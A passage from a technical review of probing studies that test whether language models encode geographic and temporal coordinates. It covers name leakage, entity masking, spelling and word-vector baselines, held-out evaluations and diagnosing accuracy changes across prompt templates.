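Swaps within a country leave the country unchanged, so they would preserve most of the R² on the world dataset. Longer texts need several swaps at once. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) exchanges names of the same category between passages from different texts. If a swap changed "Apple" to "Ford" but missed "iPhone", the passage would still point to Apple and would also contradict itself, which could affect the model in other ways.

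Replacing a name with an alias or description tests whether the result depends on the name's usual spelling, though the replacement may still identify the entity. If a probe trained on "Fenway Park" also predicts the right latitude for "the Red Sox's home stadium", it hasn't merely learned that names containing "Fenway" belong in Boston. A high score here is not evidence of a leak in the template, since the model may have recognised the stadium. A description doesn't have to be specific to identify someone. *Knowledgeless Language Models* gives the example of a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country.

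A low score with an alias is harder to interpret, because the model may not connect the alias to the entity. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well the activations of five models grouped different names for the same entity. Overall scores were between 0.66 and 0.8, where 1 would mean that each entity's mentions formed their own cluster. For pairs of names as different as "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés", which refer to the same basketball team, Llama-2-7B scored only 0.5. Its overall score also varied by layer, rising from 0.3 at layer 0 to 0.81 at layer 8 and then declining. An alias test at a single layer could therefore miss a connection that is clearer at another.

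Probing a token before the name requires no new prompt. Since a left-to-right model can't use later words, the activation at "of" in "The latitude of Fenway Park is" is the same for every place. If a different paragraph comes before each name, the score at the last token before the name shows how much that paragraph reveals. This control can't detect clues that come after the name. It also fails for BERT, in which earlier tokens can receive information from later ones, and for prompts that repeat the text. Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice and used the activation at the name in the second copy, so that it could reflect the whole sentence. The tokens just before the name in that copy come after its first appearance, so they can already carry information about it.

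### Lessons from fill-in-the-blank tests

Researchers were removing names, including names that gave away the answer, before Gurnee and Tegmark's work. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "Steve Jobs was born in …", and checked its answers instead of using probes. Many of the sentences came from LAMA, a 2019 benchmark of factual questions.

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, noticed that BERT often seemed to guess from the name. It correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. They removed questions whose answer was part of the name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. For questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death, they also asked BERT where each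 part of the name was common, and removed the original question if its correct answer was among BERT's top three.

The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% on all the questions to 20.2% on the remaining ones, and the larger BERT's fell from 30.6% to 23.0%. Poerner and colleagues also gave the smaller BERT a vector for the entity, learned from Wikipedia, in place of the name. This version scored 29.1% on all the questions and 28.2% on the remaining ones, which makes it less likely that the remaining questions were simply harder. Much of BERT's drop therefore seems to come from losing questions with helpful names.

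In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) replaced the subject with a second blank, so that BERT had to complete "… was born in …". They then compared the distribution of its answers with the distribution when the subjects were present. For more than half of the relations they tested, such as place of birth, the correlation was above 0.6.

They also built a dataset in which every answer to a given type of question was equally common. Always giving the most common answer would be right for an average of 22% of questions in LAMA but 1.7% in the new dataset. BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new dataset, while the answers it gave most often hardly changed. Its five most frequent answers made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on the new dataset, where the five most common true answers covered only 8% of questions.

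Some prompts scored well because they made BERT more likely to give common answers. For questions about where someone worked, "used to work in" gave an accuracy of 11% and "was born in" gave 40%, so a researcher choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the prompt about birthplace.

Cao and colleagues concluded that BERT was mostly guessing from the prompt, with some guidance from the subject. Their figures show that the subject still mattered, since BERT was right almost ten times as often on the balanced dataset as any constant answer could be. The correlations don't contradict this, because they compare the overall mix of answers, and two prompts can produce a similar mix while matching different answers to different people. Some of the remaining accuracy may have come from the kind of name-based guessing that Poerner and colleagues found.

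Both studies tested models that are small by current standards, but models newer than BERT also guess from names and prompts. Saynova and colleagues looked for such guessing in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2. They examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL that other researchers had used to study where models store facts, and judged that 510 probably relied on such shortcuts. They also asked the models about invented people. GPT-2 XL consistently gave Ukraine as the citizenship of "Serok Nuvrome", apparently because of the name, and Canada as that of "Balo Windhair", an answer it also favoured without the name.

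Their checks did not explain 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's consistent answers about invented entities. For instance, the model linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, perhaps by confusing the name with Arthur Schopenhauer's. Checking for known shortcuts can therefore show that an answer is suspect, but finding none doesn't prove that the model recalled a fact.

### Whether masking a name hides the entity

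Much of the recent evidence on name removal comes from finance. Researchers testing whether a model can predict share prices from old news need to keep it from recalling what happened next, and they often do this by masking the company's name. Probing studies that delete a name from ordinary prose face the same problem, because the model may still infer which entity the text is about.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, gave GPT-4o transcripts of calls between companies and investors, with the names, numbers, places and dates masked. The model identified more than 85% of the calls by each of seven large technology companies, including every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. These companies are among the most discussed in the world, but GPT-4o also identified a masked transcript from Ethan Allen, a much smaller furniture company, and gave the correct quarter and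 year. That transcript mentioned little more than shipping delays, a large order, retail design centres and a change in tax law.

More persistent masking has had better results. Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic have one language model mask and paraphrase a text repeatedly until another model fails to recognise the company. They did this to more than 500,000 news articles, after which ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance, according to the abstract of Mullins's talk at the Universidad de Chile. That success depends partly on the stopping rule, and a stronger model might recognise more. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used the same general approach on the Ethan Allen transcript, and GPT-4o still identified it.

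Newer models can also recognise companies in masked news. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 400 masked summaries of 2025 company news, asking them to choose the company from four candidates. Commercial models released in October 2026 were right in 62–74% of cases, while Laya, a model with downloadable weights, was right in 32%.

The baseline for this test was 28%, slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers had chosen four candidates from the same sector, with similar sizes and amounts of news coverage. With randomly chosen alternatives, a guess based only on the amount of news would have been right 36% of the time, because the true company always had some news. Laya's 32% would then have looked worse than a guess made without reading the text. A similar test for places should offer candidates of the same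 type and prominence, such as four American ballparks.

Removing dates can fail in the same way. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-6-luna on undated summaries of the economy in 147 months. The model named the exact month in 81% of attempts, presumably from details such as prices, policy settings and headlines.

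A model may recognise an entity without using what it remembers about it. Dehkordi and colleagues found that restoring the company names did not improve the price predictions of the model that had recognised the most companies. The study of undated summaries likewise found no sign of remembered values in the model's forecasts. A probe's high score on masked text could therefore come from the remaining words or from facts the model recalled after identifying the entity. Putting an invented stadium into the same text would not separate these explanations, because the surrounding clues could still lead the model to Fenway Park. A probe on the words alone, without the language model, would help by showing how much the text reveals.

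Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model may fail to identify a company and still use what it knows about the industry or the period, so a failure to name the entity doesn't prove that the information is gone. Along with identification tests, they looked for remembered values in embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text. Embeddings of prompts that leave out the value, such as "In Q4 2020, the earliest estimate of the US GDP growth rate was", helped to predict inflation and unemployment.

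The date in these prompts is a clue, just as the country is in a prompt about a place. Unemployment usually changes slowly, so if neighbouring quarters are on opposite sides of the train-test split, a regression can estimate the missing value from the date alone. To show that the embeddings contain remembered values, the regression would need to be more accurate than a simple prediction from the surrounding quarters.

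*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) responds to the failures of masking by measuring the influence of remembered outcomes instead of trying to remove it. Masking can also remove useful information. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini read investor calls and estimate the risk of a credit downgrade. Masking the text made the estimates less accurate, even though the calls took place after the model's training data ended and it could not have remembered the outcomes.

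Wu and colleagues traced about 41% of this loss to evidence that disappeared or that the model replaced with another passage. The other 59% came from the model judging the same passage differently. For example, laying off 10,000 people may suggest trouble at a struggling retailer but careful management at a profitable technology company. Without the company's name and the number, the model cannot tell these cases apart. Masking can therefore lower a probe's score by changing how the model interprets the remaining words, as well as by removing what the name itself contributed.

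A researcher can learn more by testing the name and its context separately and together. Suppose a probe reaches an R² of 0.80 with only the name, 0.50 with a paragraph that omits the name, and 0.85 with both. Adding the name to the paragraph raises R² by 0.35, much less than the 0.80 the name reaches alone, probably because both reveal roughly where the place is. Readers need both the 0.80 and the 0.35 to see how much a probe can learn from the name and how much of that information was already in the paragraph.

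## Measuring what the name alone gives away

"Iowa's Dallas County" includes the name of the state, so a probe could place the county fairly well even if the language model only carried the word "Iowa" forward to the last token. To measure how much the name alone gives away, we can train a predictor on the name without using the language model, test it on the same places, and see how much better the probe does. Deleting the name can't measure this, because that removes the clue too.

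### How the clues got into the names

Gurnee and Tegmark put some of the clues in the names on purpose. They included the state because the United States has 31 Washington Counties, and many other places are so obscure that Llama-2 might not recognise them without it. Moving the state to the front of the name changed the token the probe reads but kept the clue.

Titles had a similar problem. "It" is ambiguous on its own, so the entertainment dataset uses "Stephen King's It". The author's name identifies the novel, but also narrows down the date for any model that has learned when King was writing, even if the model has learned nothing about this book.

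Other clues are accidental. The name "Blanche of Castile" sounds medieval. One headline in the dataset is "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", and hardly any headline before 2020 would have mentioned social distancing. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the United Kingdom had many more railway stations in their data than any other country, so the word "station" suggests that a place is in Britain.

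Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that a network has learned a model of the world only if no equally simple function of its input data would give the same result. If a linear probe finds latitude in the activations, for example, this rule requires that a linear function of the input fail to find it. The paper says more work is needed before anyone can call Gurnee and Tegmark's maps learned.

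For a language model, "input data" could mean the string in the prompt or the statistics of the text it was trained on. Garg measured what the spelling of the string reveals, and Barenholtz measured what word statistics reveal.

### A floor from spelling

A character n-gram is a string of n consecutive characters. "Iowa" contains the 2-grams "Io", "ow" and "wa", the 3-grams "Iow" and "owa", and the 4-gram "Iowa". Garg counted all the 2-, 3- and 4-grams in each name and trained predictors on the counts. If the training set contains other places in Iowa, a predictor can learn that "Iowa" goes with a latitude of about 42 degrees. It can also learn that certain letter combinations are common in Polish or Vietnamese names.

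Garg used the same strings, targets and training and test sets as Gurnee and Tegmark. Garg tried four predictors: a ridge regression, a small neural network and two versions of gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Garg chose the predictor that did best on a validation set taken from the training data, then scored it once on the test set.

The result is an estimate of what Garg calls the floor. If T is the target and O is the simple information, here the n-gram counts, then

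floor = 1 − (average variance of T among items with the same O) / (variance of T)

This is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from O. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O, and the headroom is the difference between the two. Garg then expresses the probe's R² as a share of the headroom:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the five places in the earlier examples, knowing only the region gave an R² of 0.68, and the invented bare-name probe scored 0.80. With a ceiling of 1, U is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.12/0.32 ≈ 0.38, so the probe recovered a little over a third of the variance that the region left unexplained.

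The ceiling is important when the input doesn't fully determine the answer. In one of Garg's experiments, small models learned to combine the results of several studies, and Garg then tested them on noisier data. A probe's R² for one step of the calculation fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling, which Garg could calculate exactly, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the model was recovering about the same share of the available headroom as before. Without the ceiling, the drop in R² would have looked like a failure of the model.

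For place names, nobody can calculate the ceiling. Training a predictor on the names would not estimate it either, because the training places don't supply the knowledge needed to locate another city from its name. Garg therefore sets the ceiling to 1, the highest possible value. The true ceiling must be lower when several places share a name such as "City Hall", and setting the ceiling too high makes a positive U too small.

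The next table gives results for all six datasets. Calculating U from the rounded floors can give a different last digit from the one shown.

| Dataset | Spelling floor (95% interval) | Probe R², 7B | Probe R², 70B | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | 0.219 | 0.359 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
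| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59–0.62) | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 (0.05–0.28) | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 (0.43–0.47) | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

For world places and Llama-2-70B, the calculation is

U = (0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.301/0.39 ≈ 0.77

Spelling alone reaches two-thirds of the probe's R², but the probe still recovers about three-quarters of what spelling leaves unexplained. For New York City,

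U = (0.359 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.029/0.67 ≈ 0.04

and the probe's score is inside the floor's interval. The 7B model's probe does worse than spelling.

The floor also changes how the datasets compare. The 7B probes have almost the same R² for historical figures and entertainment, 0.785 and 0.788. Spelling predicts a figure's year of death much better than it predicts the release date of a song, film or book, so U is 0.46 for historical figures and 0.75 for entertainment.

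### Reading the New York result

Garg attributes the New York floor to borough names and numbers in the strings. A place with "Bronx" in its name is in the north of the city, and Manhattan's street numbers rise towards the north.

Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model improved most over the smaller ones on New York, and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg's floor allows another explanation, that larger models make better use of the same borough names and numbers.

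A probe can score below the floor even when the language model received the whole name, because the probe reads one activation at one layer, which need not preserve every detail of the spelling. The comparison also gives spelling an advantage, because Garg could choose a nonlinear predictor while the published probes are linear. That advantage probably isn't the main reason for the low scores, since Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probes did even worse on New York.

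A probe that scores near the floor does not necessarily rely on spelling, because two predictors can have the same R² and be right about different places. To check, a researcher could use the conditional method of Hewitt and colleagues and train a probe on the n-gram counts and the activations together. Suppose that the combined probe reached 0.50 for New York, where the floor is 0.33 and U for the activations alone is 0.04. The activations would then add 0.17 to the floor, or a quarter of the headroom. U understates what the activations add whenever they have lost some of the clues in the spelling.

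### When a floor is too low

Garg describes the floors as lower estimates because a better predictor or richer features could raise them. A floor that is too low makes U too high, while the ceiling of 1 has the opposite effect, so Garg treats U as approximate.

For world places, the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact floor. If a better predictor raised the floor from 0.61 to 0.80, U for the 70B model would fall from 0.77 to 0.56, still more than half of the headroom. The result for headlines is more sensitive to the floor. For the 7B model, raising the floor from 0.45 to 0.55 would lower U from 0.21 to 0.03.

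Entertainment has the least certain floor, but U for the 70B model stays between 0.85 and 0.88 across the floor's whole interval. A more serious problem is that the floor does not account for the most obvious clue, the creator's identity. Garg suggests that the floor may be low because the data are split by creator. If "Stephen King's It" is in the test set, no other King title is in the training set, so a spelling predictor cannot learn when King was writing. Llama-2 may have learned this from its own training text. A U of 0.86 therefore combines information about each work with information about its creator. Probing the creator's name without the title, as in "Stephen King's", would show how much of the score the creator accounts for.

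### How word statistics can contain a map

Spelling does little to help locate the "Caspian Sea" if no place in the training set has a similar name. But the word "Caspian" often appears in text near "Azerbaijan" and "Turkmenistan", which is a good clue to where the sea is. Static word vectors record this kind of information. Each word has one vector, which is learned from the words that occur near it and is the same in every sentence.

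*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how coordinates can end up in such vectors. The explanation starts with how often two words appear close together, compared with how often they would if they were unrelated. If two town names each appear in one passage per thousand, they would appear together by chance in one passage per million. If they appear together in two per million, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. Common methods for training word vectors compress something close to a table of these logarithms for every pair of words.

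Karkada and colleagues then assume that the ratio depends only on how far apart two places or dates are. Under that assumption, they prove that the vectors trace out waves. For evenly spaced dates, with x as the position on the timeline and the ratio falling off exponentially with distance, the vector has the form

[a₁ sin(k₁x), a₂ cos(k₂x), a₃ sin(k₃x), …]

apart from some centring and scaling. The first waves are the longest and have the largest amplitudes. A linear probe predicts x by adding up the waves with suitable weights, because a sum of enough sine waves can come close to a straight line. Each extra wave makes the prediction more precise. Karkada and colleagues found these patterns in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

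The vectors for the months kept their circular arrangement even after researchers removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. Many other words, such as those for seasonal weather and holidays, also depend on the time of year, so the months' positions can be recovered from those words. Similarly, vectors learned from text that never mentions Boston and New York together could still place the two cities near each other.

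### Word vectors and entity vectors

Barenholtz tried static vectors on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures. The simplest version averages the vectors of the words in a name, so "Caspian Sea" becomes the midpoint between "Caspian" and "Sea". With ridge regression and the original split, three widely used sets of word vectors had these scores:

| Word vectors | R², world places | R², year of death |
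|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| Word2Vec | 0.560 | 0.421 |
| fastText | 0.590 | 0.574 |

These scores exclude names with no words in the vocabulary, which make up 8–15% of places and 2–3% of figures. They are close to Garg's spelling floors of 0.61 and 0.60, even though the two methods use different clues. A predictor that used both kinds of clue might do better than either method, which is another reason to think the floors could be higher.

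To see where the geographic information came from, Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to those of places in a particular direction. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", western places to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern places to "mozambican" and "dengue". Some of these similarities correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

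An averaged vector can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has one vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is trained to predict the words around links to its article and the articles linked with it. Poerner and colleagues had used the same kind of vector to replace names in BERT's input.

Only 89% of the places and 63% of the figures had an article vector, so Barenholtz compared all the methods on those items. The first number in each pair is for latitude and the second for longitude.

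| Method | R², places | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
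| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The two Wikipedia2Vec rows come from the same text and training run, so the difference between them (0.18 for latitude and 0.15 for year of death) is a good estimate of how much it helps to know which place or person a name refers to.

With that help, the article vectors predict year of death about as well as Llama-2-7B does. The difference in R² is 0.01 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.05). For coordinates, Llama-2's R² is higher by 0.11 (interval 0.07 to 0.24).

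All of these scores are somewhat inflated, because every method does better on items that have their own article vector. A Llama-2-7B probe trained on all the places scored 0.70 for latitude and 0.71 for longitude on places without an article vector, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 on places with one.

The article vectors and Pythia have similar R² on places, but Pythia's median error is half as large. A few places predicted to be on the wrong continent can dominate R², while the size of the worst errors doesn't affect the median. Pythia must therefore be much more accurate on typical places, but large errors on a smaller number of places cancel that advantage in R².

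Article vectors aren't fully comparable to a language model, because Barenholtz supplied the identity of each entity. Llama-2 has to identify the stadium from the tokens in "Fenway Park", while the article vector is already matched to it. Many of the places also come from Wikipedia, which may favour vectors trained on it. Barenholtz calls the vectors an existence proof that, once someone has identified the entity, fixed word associations are enough for most of the probe's accuracy. They don't establish that the probe's accuracy on Llama-2 arises in the same way.

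### What Llama-2 adds

Putting a name's tokens back together can't fully explain the gap between averaged word vectors and Llama-2. Barenholtz averaged Llama-2-7B's own input vectors, before any layer had processed them, over all the tokens in each name. On a slightly larger set of places, this gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both from the best layer, so the layers in between raise R² by about 0.3.

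The Llama-2 probe's larger input doesn't explain the gap either. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, compared with 300 in each static vector, but when Barenholtz reduced the activations to 300 numbers, the probe's scores fell only to 0.86 and 0.87.

Much of the improvement from the layers comes from better sorting by country and century. Those groups account for almost all of the variance, as the country and century averages showed earlier. For the places in the table, the correlation between predicted and true latitude within countries is 0.36 for Llama-2-7B, 0.25 for the article vectors and 0.07 for GloVe. Within centuries, no method has a correlation above 0.14, so none orders people from the same century as well as a good timeline would.

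Barenholtz's other results suggest that these correlations understate how much local geography the activations contain. The probe trained after removing the country from Llama-2-7B's activations had an R² near zero, but its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe.

The two findings are compatible. Only about 4% of the variance in latitude is within countries, and a correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of that (0.55²), which adds only 0.012 to R². An ordinary probe gains far more from getting countries right, so its training gives little weight to the order of places within them. Researchers who want to know about local geography should train a probe for it rather than rely on one trained on the whole world.

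Some of this local information is also present in static word vectors. When Barenholtz removed the part of the activations that those vectors could predict, the within-country correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing a random part of the same size left them almost unchanged, at 0.54 and 0.52. Most of the ordering within countries therefore remained, but the much weaker correlation within centuries fell from 0.13 to 0.03.

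### Testing on places and periods the probe has not seen

When the data is split at random, the probe can learn each country's location from the training places in that country. Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether it could locate places without this help by leaving one country at a time out of the training set. They did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years for the other datasets. If the activations held only the separate country directions described earlier, a probe trained without France could not locate French towns.

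Proximity error, the measure used for these results, is the share of other items whose predictions are closer to an item's true location than its own prediction. In the first example with five places, the predicted latitude for Fenway Park was 40, and its true latitude is 42. Of the other four predictions, only Columbia University's, at exactly 42, was closer, so Fenway Park's error is 0.25. Zero is perfect, and random predictions score 0.5.

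In a separate test, they left out one type of entity at a time, such as natural landmarks or books, to see whether a probe trained on the other types would still work on the omitted type. The table gives average errors for Llama-2-70B. The two columns for the normal split differ partly because the second test covers only the less common types.

| Dataset | Left out | Normal split | Left out of training | Types, normal split | Type left out of training |
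|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Entertainment | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The error for countries more than doubles but stays far below 0.5, so the activations must contain more than unrelated country labels. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They add that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result. If the activations only mark French towns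 as European, a probe could still place them near Spain and Germany.

New York again has the weakest result. With the borough missing from the training set, the error is 0.433, close to random. This fits Garg's finding that borough names provide much of the signal, since a predictor can't learn where "Bronx" is without examples from the Bronx.

The results for time are stronger, but when a century is left out, the probe can usually learn from the centuries on both sides. Barenholtz made the task harder by leaving out whole continents and long periods. When each of five continents was left out in turn, Llama-2-7B's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. For places in the Americas, the median error in longitude was 152 degrees. The word vectors and article vectors also scored below zero.

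These failures don't rule out a map in the activations. A linear probe trained without the Americas has no examples from most of the western half of the longitude scale, so it must extrapolate far beyond its training data. If the model represented places as points on a globe, a linear formula for longitude that worked in Europe and Asia would fail in the Americas, even if the globe were accurate.

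With five long periods, Llama-2 did better than the static vectors, with an R² of 0.19 against −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the article vectors. Pythia scored 0.11. The article vectors had matched Llama-2 on year of death under the random split, so this gap is one of the clearer signs that similar scores can come from different information. An R² of 0.19 is still low, and the median error for people who died after 1815 was 337 years.

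### What would separate names, associations and maps

A probe that scores above Garg's floor, as one does for world places, is more accurate than the spelling of the names allows, but the comparison doesn't identify what information produces the extra accuracy. A model might store the facts that Fenway Park is in Boston and that Boston is in the northeast, or it might store something more like coordinates. Either would raise the probe's score above the floor.

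Barenholtz's vectors test what associations alone can do, but they capture those associations only weakly, because they ignore word order and give each word the same vector in every context. Llama-2 also learned from far more text than the vectors were built from. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether its smaller errors come from richer associations, a different kind of representation, or both. If Karkada and colleagues are right, the associations themselves contain a blurred map, so the two explanations aren't sharply distinct.

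Choosing misleading names would make the test sharper. Poerner and colleagues partly did this by filtering out questions with helpful names, which removed 58% of those about native languages. For places, a researcher could train a model to predict location from spelling, then look at the probe's errors on places whose spelling suggests the wrong region. The comparison should use distances in kilometres, because R² depends on how spread out the places are, and the selected places will have a different spread from the full test set.

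Manhattan Beach, for example, is in California. A probe that depends on the separate words should put it near New York, while one that uses the model's recognition of the city should put it near Los Angeles. An article vector would probably pass this test too, because it belongs to the right city. A correct answer would therefore be evidence that the model had identified the place, but the researcher would still need the tests with missing regions to look for a map.

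## Finding out why accuracy changed

Suppose a latitude probe's R² falls from 0.90 on bare names to 0.61 when a researcher puts a question before each name. The model may no longer be retrieving the latitude, or the latitude may still be in the activation in a form this probe can't use. The program may also have saved the activation from the wrong token. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Cause | Sign | Test |
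|---|---|---|
| The probe reads a different token | The score changes sharply with the template's last word or punctuation mark | Print the token at the saved position, and probe its neighbours |
| The tokenizer splits the name differently | Most of the loss comes from names whose tokens changed | Give the model the same letters in a different split |
| The information lies along a different direction | The old probe fails, but a retrained one works | Train under each template and test under all of them |
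| The prompt adds variation unrelated to the target | A retrained probe does worse, and its prediction for a name changes with the added words | Add the same words to every name, or average over several versions |
| The information is gone | Retrained probes do worse at every layer and token | Search other layers and tokens, and try a nonlinear probe |

### Checking the tokens

Mistakes about tokens are easy to check for, and they can spoil every other comparison without causing an error message. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) points out that the "Space" in "Space Needle" could also begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so a model can't connect it with Seattle before reaching "Needle". A program that saves the activation one token too early will save the one at "Space". If a program always saves the activation at the last token of the prompt, it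 will use "Park" for the name "Fenway Park" alone but the question mark for "Where is Fenway Park?".

The left-to-right rule gives a quick check. The activation at "Park" should be the same in "Fenway Park" and in "Fenway Park is a baseball stadium", apart from rounding. If it isn't, either the program saved the activation from the wrong position or the tokenizer split the name differently in the two texts.

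A different split matters because the model has to recombine the pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the last piece of a two-token word attends strongly to the first piece in the first two or three layers, and much less after that. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how well Llama-2-7B recombines the pieces. They artificially split English words that are normally single tokens, and compared the activation at the last piece with the activation for the whole word near the end of the model.

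The model's next-token predictions depended heavily on the quality of the match. Among the fifth of splits with the closest match, the model's top prediction was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the fifth with the poorest match. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" worked well, but when the pieces were "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had started a new word.

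Busigin and Pinter then copied parts of the activations from successful splits into failed ones. In a very early layer, attention brought a signal from the first piece to the last, and the MLP combined it with the last piece. Longer splits took more layers, with two-piece words mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. A probe at layer 3 could therefore lose accuracy under a new split simply because the model had not finished assembling the name. This explanation is unlikely for a probe 60% of the way through the model.

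The experiment needed a whole-word token for comparison, which excludes most names. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) used real names from news text. They trained a vector that prompted a model to write out a full name from the activation at the name's last token. Phi-2 reproduced 64% of names exactly, and 93% when it could also see the original text. The activation therefore often lacks the complete spelling, although many of the wrong answers were close in meaning to the right name. A name's frequency in training text mattered more than its number of tokens.

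This makes capital letters harder to interpret. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that capitals lower probe scores because they interfere with assembling the name from its tokens. But "FENWAY PARK" is a much rarer string than "Fenway Park", and rarity alone could make the stadium harder to recognise. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could keep the normal letters and force an unusual split, such as "Fe", "nway" and "Park". If accuracy falls as much as it does with capitals, the split is enough to explain the loss, but if accuracy hardly changes, rarity is the better explanation.

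### The grid of templates

Once the tokens are right, the most useful experiment is to train a probe under each template and test every probe under every template. The results form a grid, with retrained probes on the diagonal and transferred probes in the other cells. Every template must use the same split of places into training and test sets, or a transferred probe could be tested on places it was trained on.

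The scores in this grid are invented:

| Trained on | Tested on bare name | Tested on question | Tested on capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare name | **0.90** | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Question | 0.61 | **0.90** | 0.35 |
| Capitals | 0.86 | 0.52 | **0.70** |

The diagonal shows that the question and the capitals lower accuracy for different reasons. A probe retrained on the question recovers the full 0.90, so the question has moved the information without destroying any of it. A probe retrained on capitals reaches only 0.70, barely better than the bare-name probe's 0.64, so the original direction is still good but there is less information along it. A researcher who had only the bare-name probe would see just the top row, where both changes lower accuracy by about the same amount, and could not tell the two causes apart.

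The bottom left cell supports this reading. The probe trained on capitals scores 0.86 on bare names, higher than on the prompts it was trained on, because bare names are easier and latitude lies in the same direction for both.

These numbers come from a simple model in which latitude is scaled to have a variance of 1, and each activation holds the latitude along one direction, plus independent noise in every direction. The noise has a variance v of 0.111 for the bare name and the question, and 0.43 for capitals. A retrained probe's best weight and its R² are both 1/(1 + v), which gives 0.90 and 0.70 respectively.

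The question turns the latitude direction by 60 degrees. Since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, the bare-name probe now picks up half of the latitude. With its weight of 0.9, it predicts 0.45 times the latitude, plus 0.9 times the noise. Its R² is

1 − (1 − 0.45)² − 0.9² × 0.111 = 1 − 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.61

A researcher can find out what kind of change occurred by repairing the old probe in stages. Refitting only its constant corrects a shift that is the same for every place. Multiplying its output by a new factor as well corrects predictions that are all too large or too small. In the example, these two repairs raise the bare-name probe's accuracy on capitals from 0.64 to 0.70, which matches full retraining. On the question, they raise it from 0.61 to only 0.69, while full retraining reaches 0.90. The remaining gap must come from a change of direction.

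A single probe may work for both templates even when transfer between them is poor. In this example, a probe trained on bare names and questions together would have a direction halfway between the directions for the two templates, and would score 0.87 on each. Training on bare names alone doesn't favor that direction, because the training data contains no questions.

A low score on the diagonal shows only that a linear probe finds less information at one layer and one token. The information might be clearer at another layer, particularly if the new prompt changes how many layers the model takes to identify the entity. In Llama-2-7B, for instance, Sakata and colleagues found that activations for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at layer 0 and clearly separated by layer 8. A researcher should test other layers and nearby tokens before concluding that the information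 is gone.

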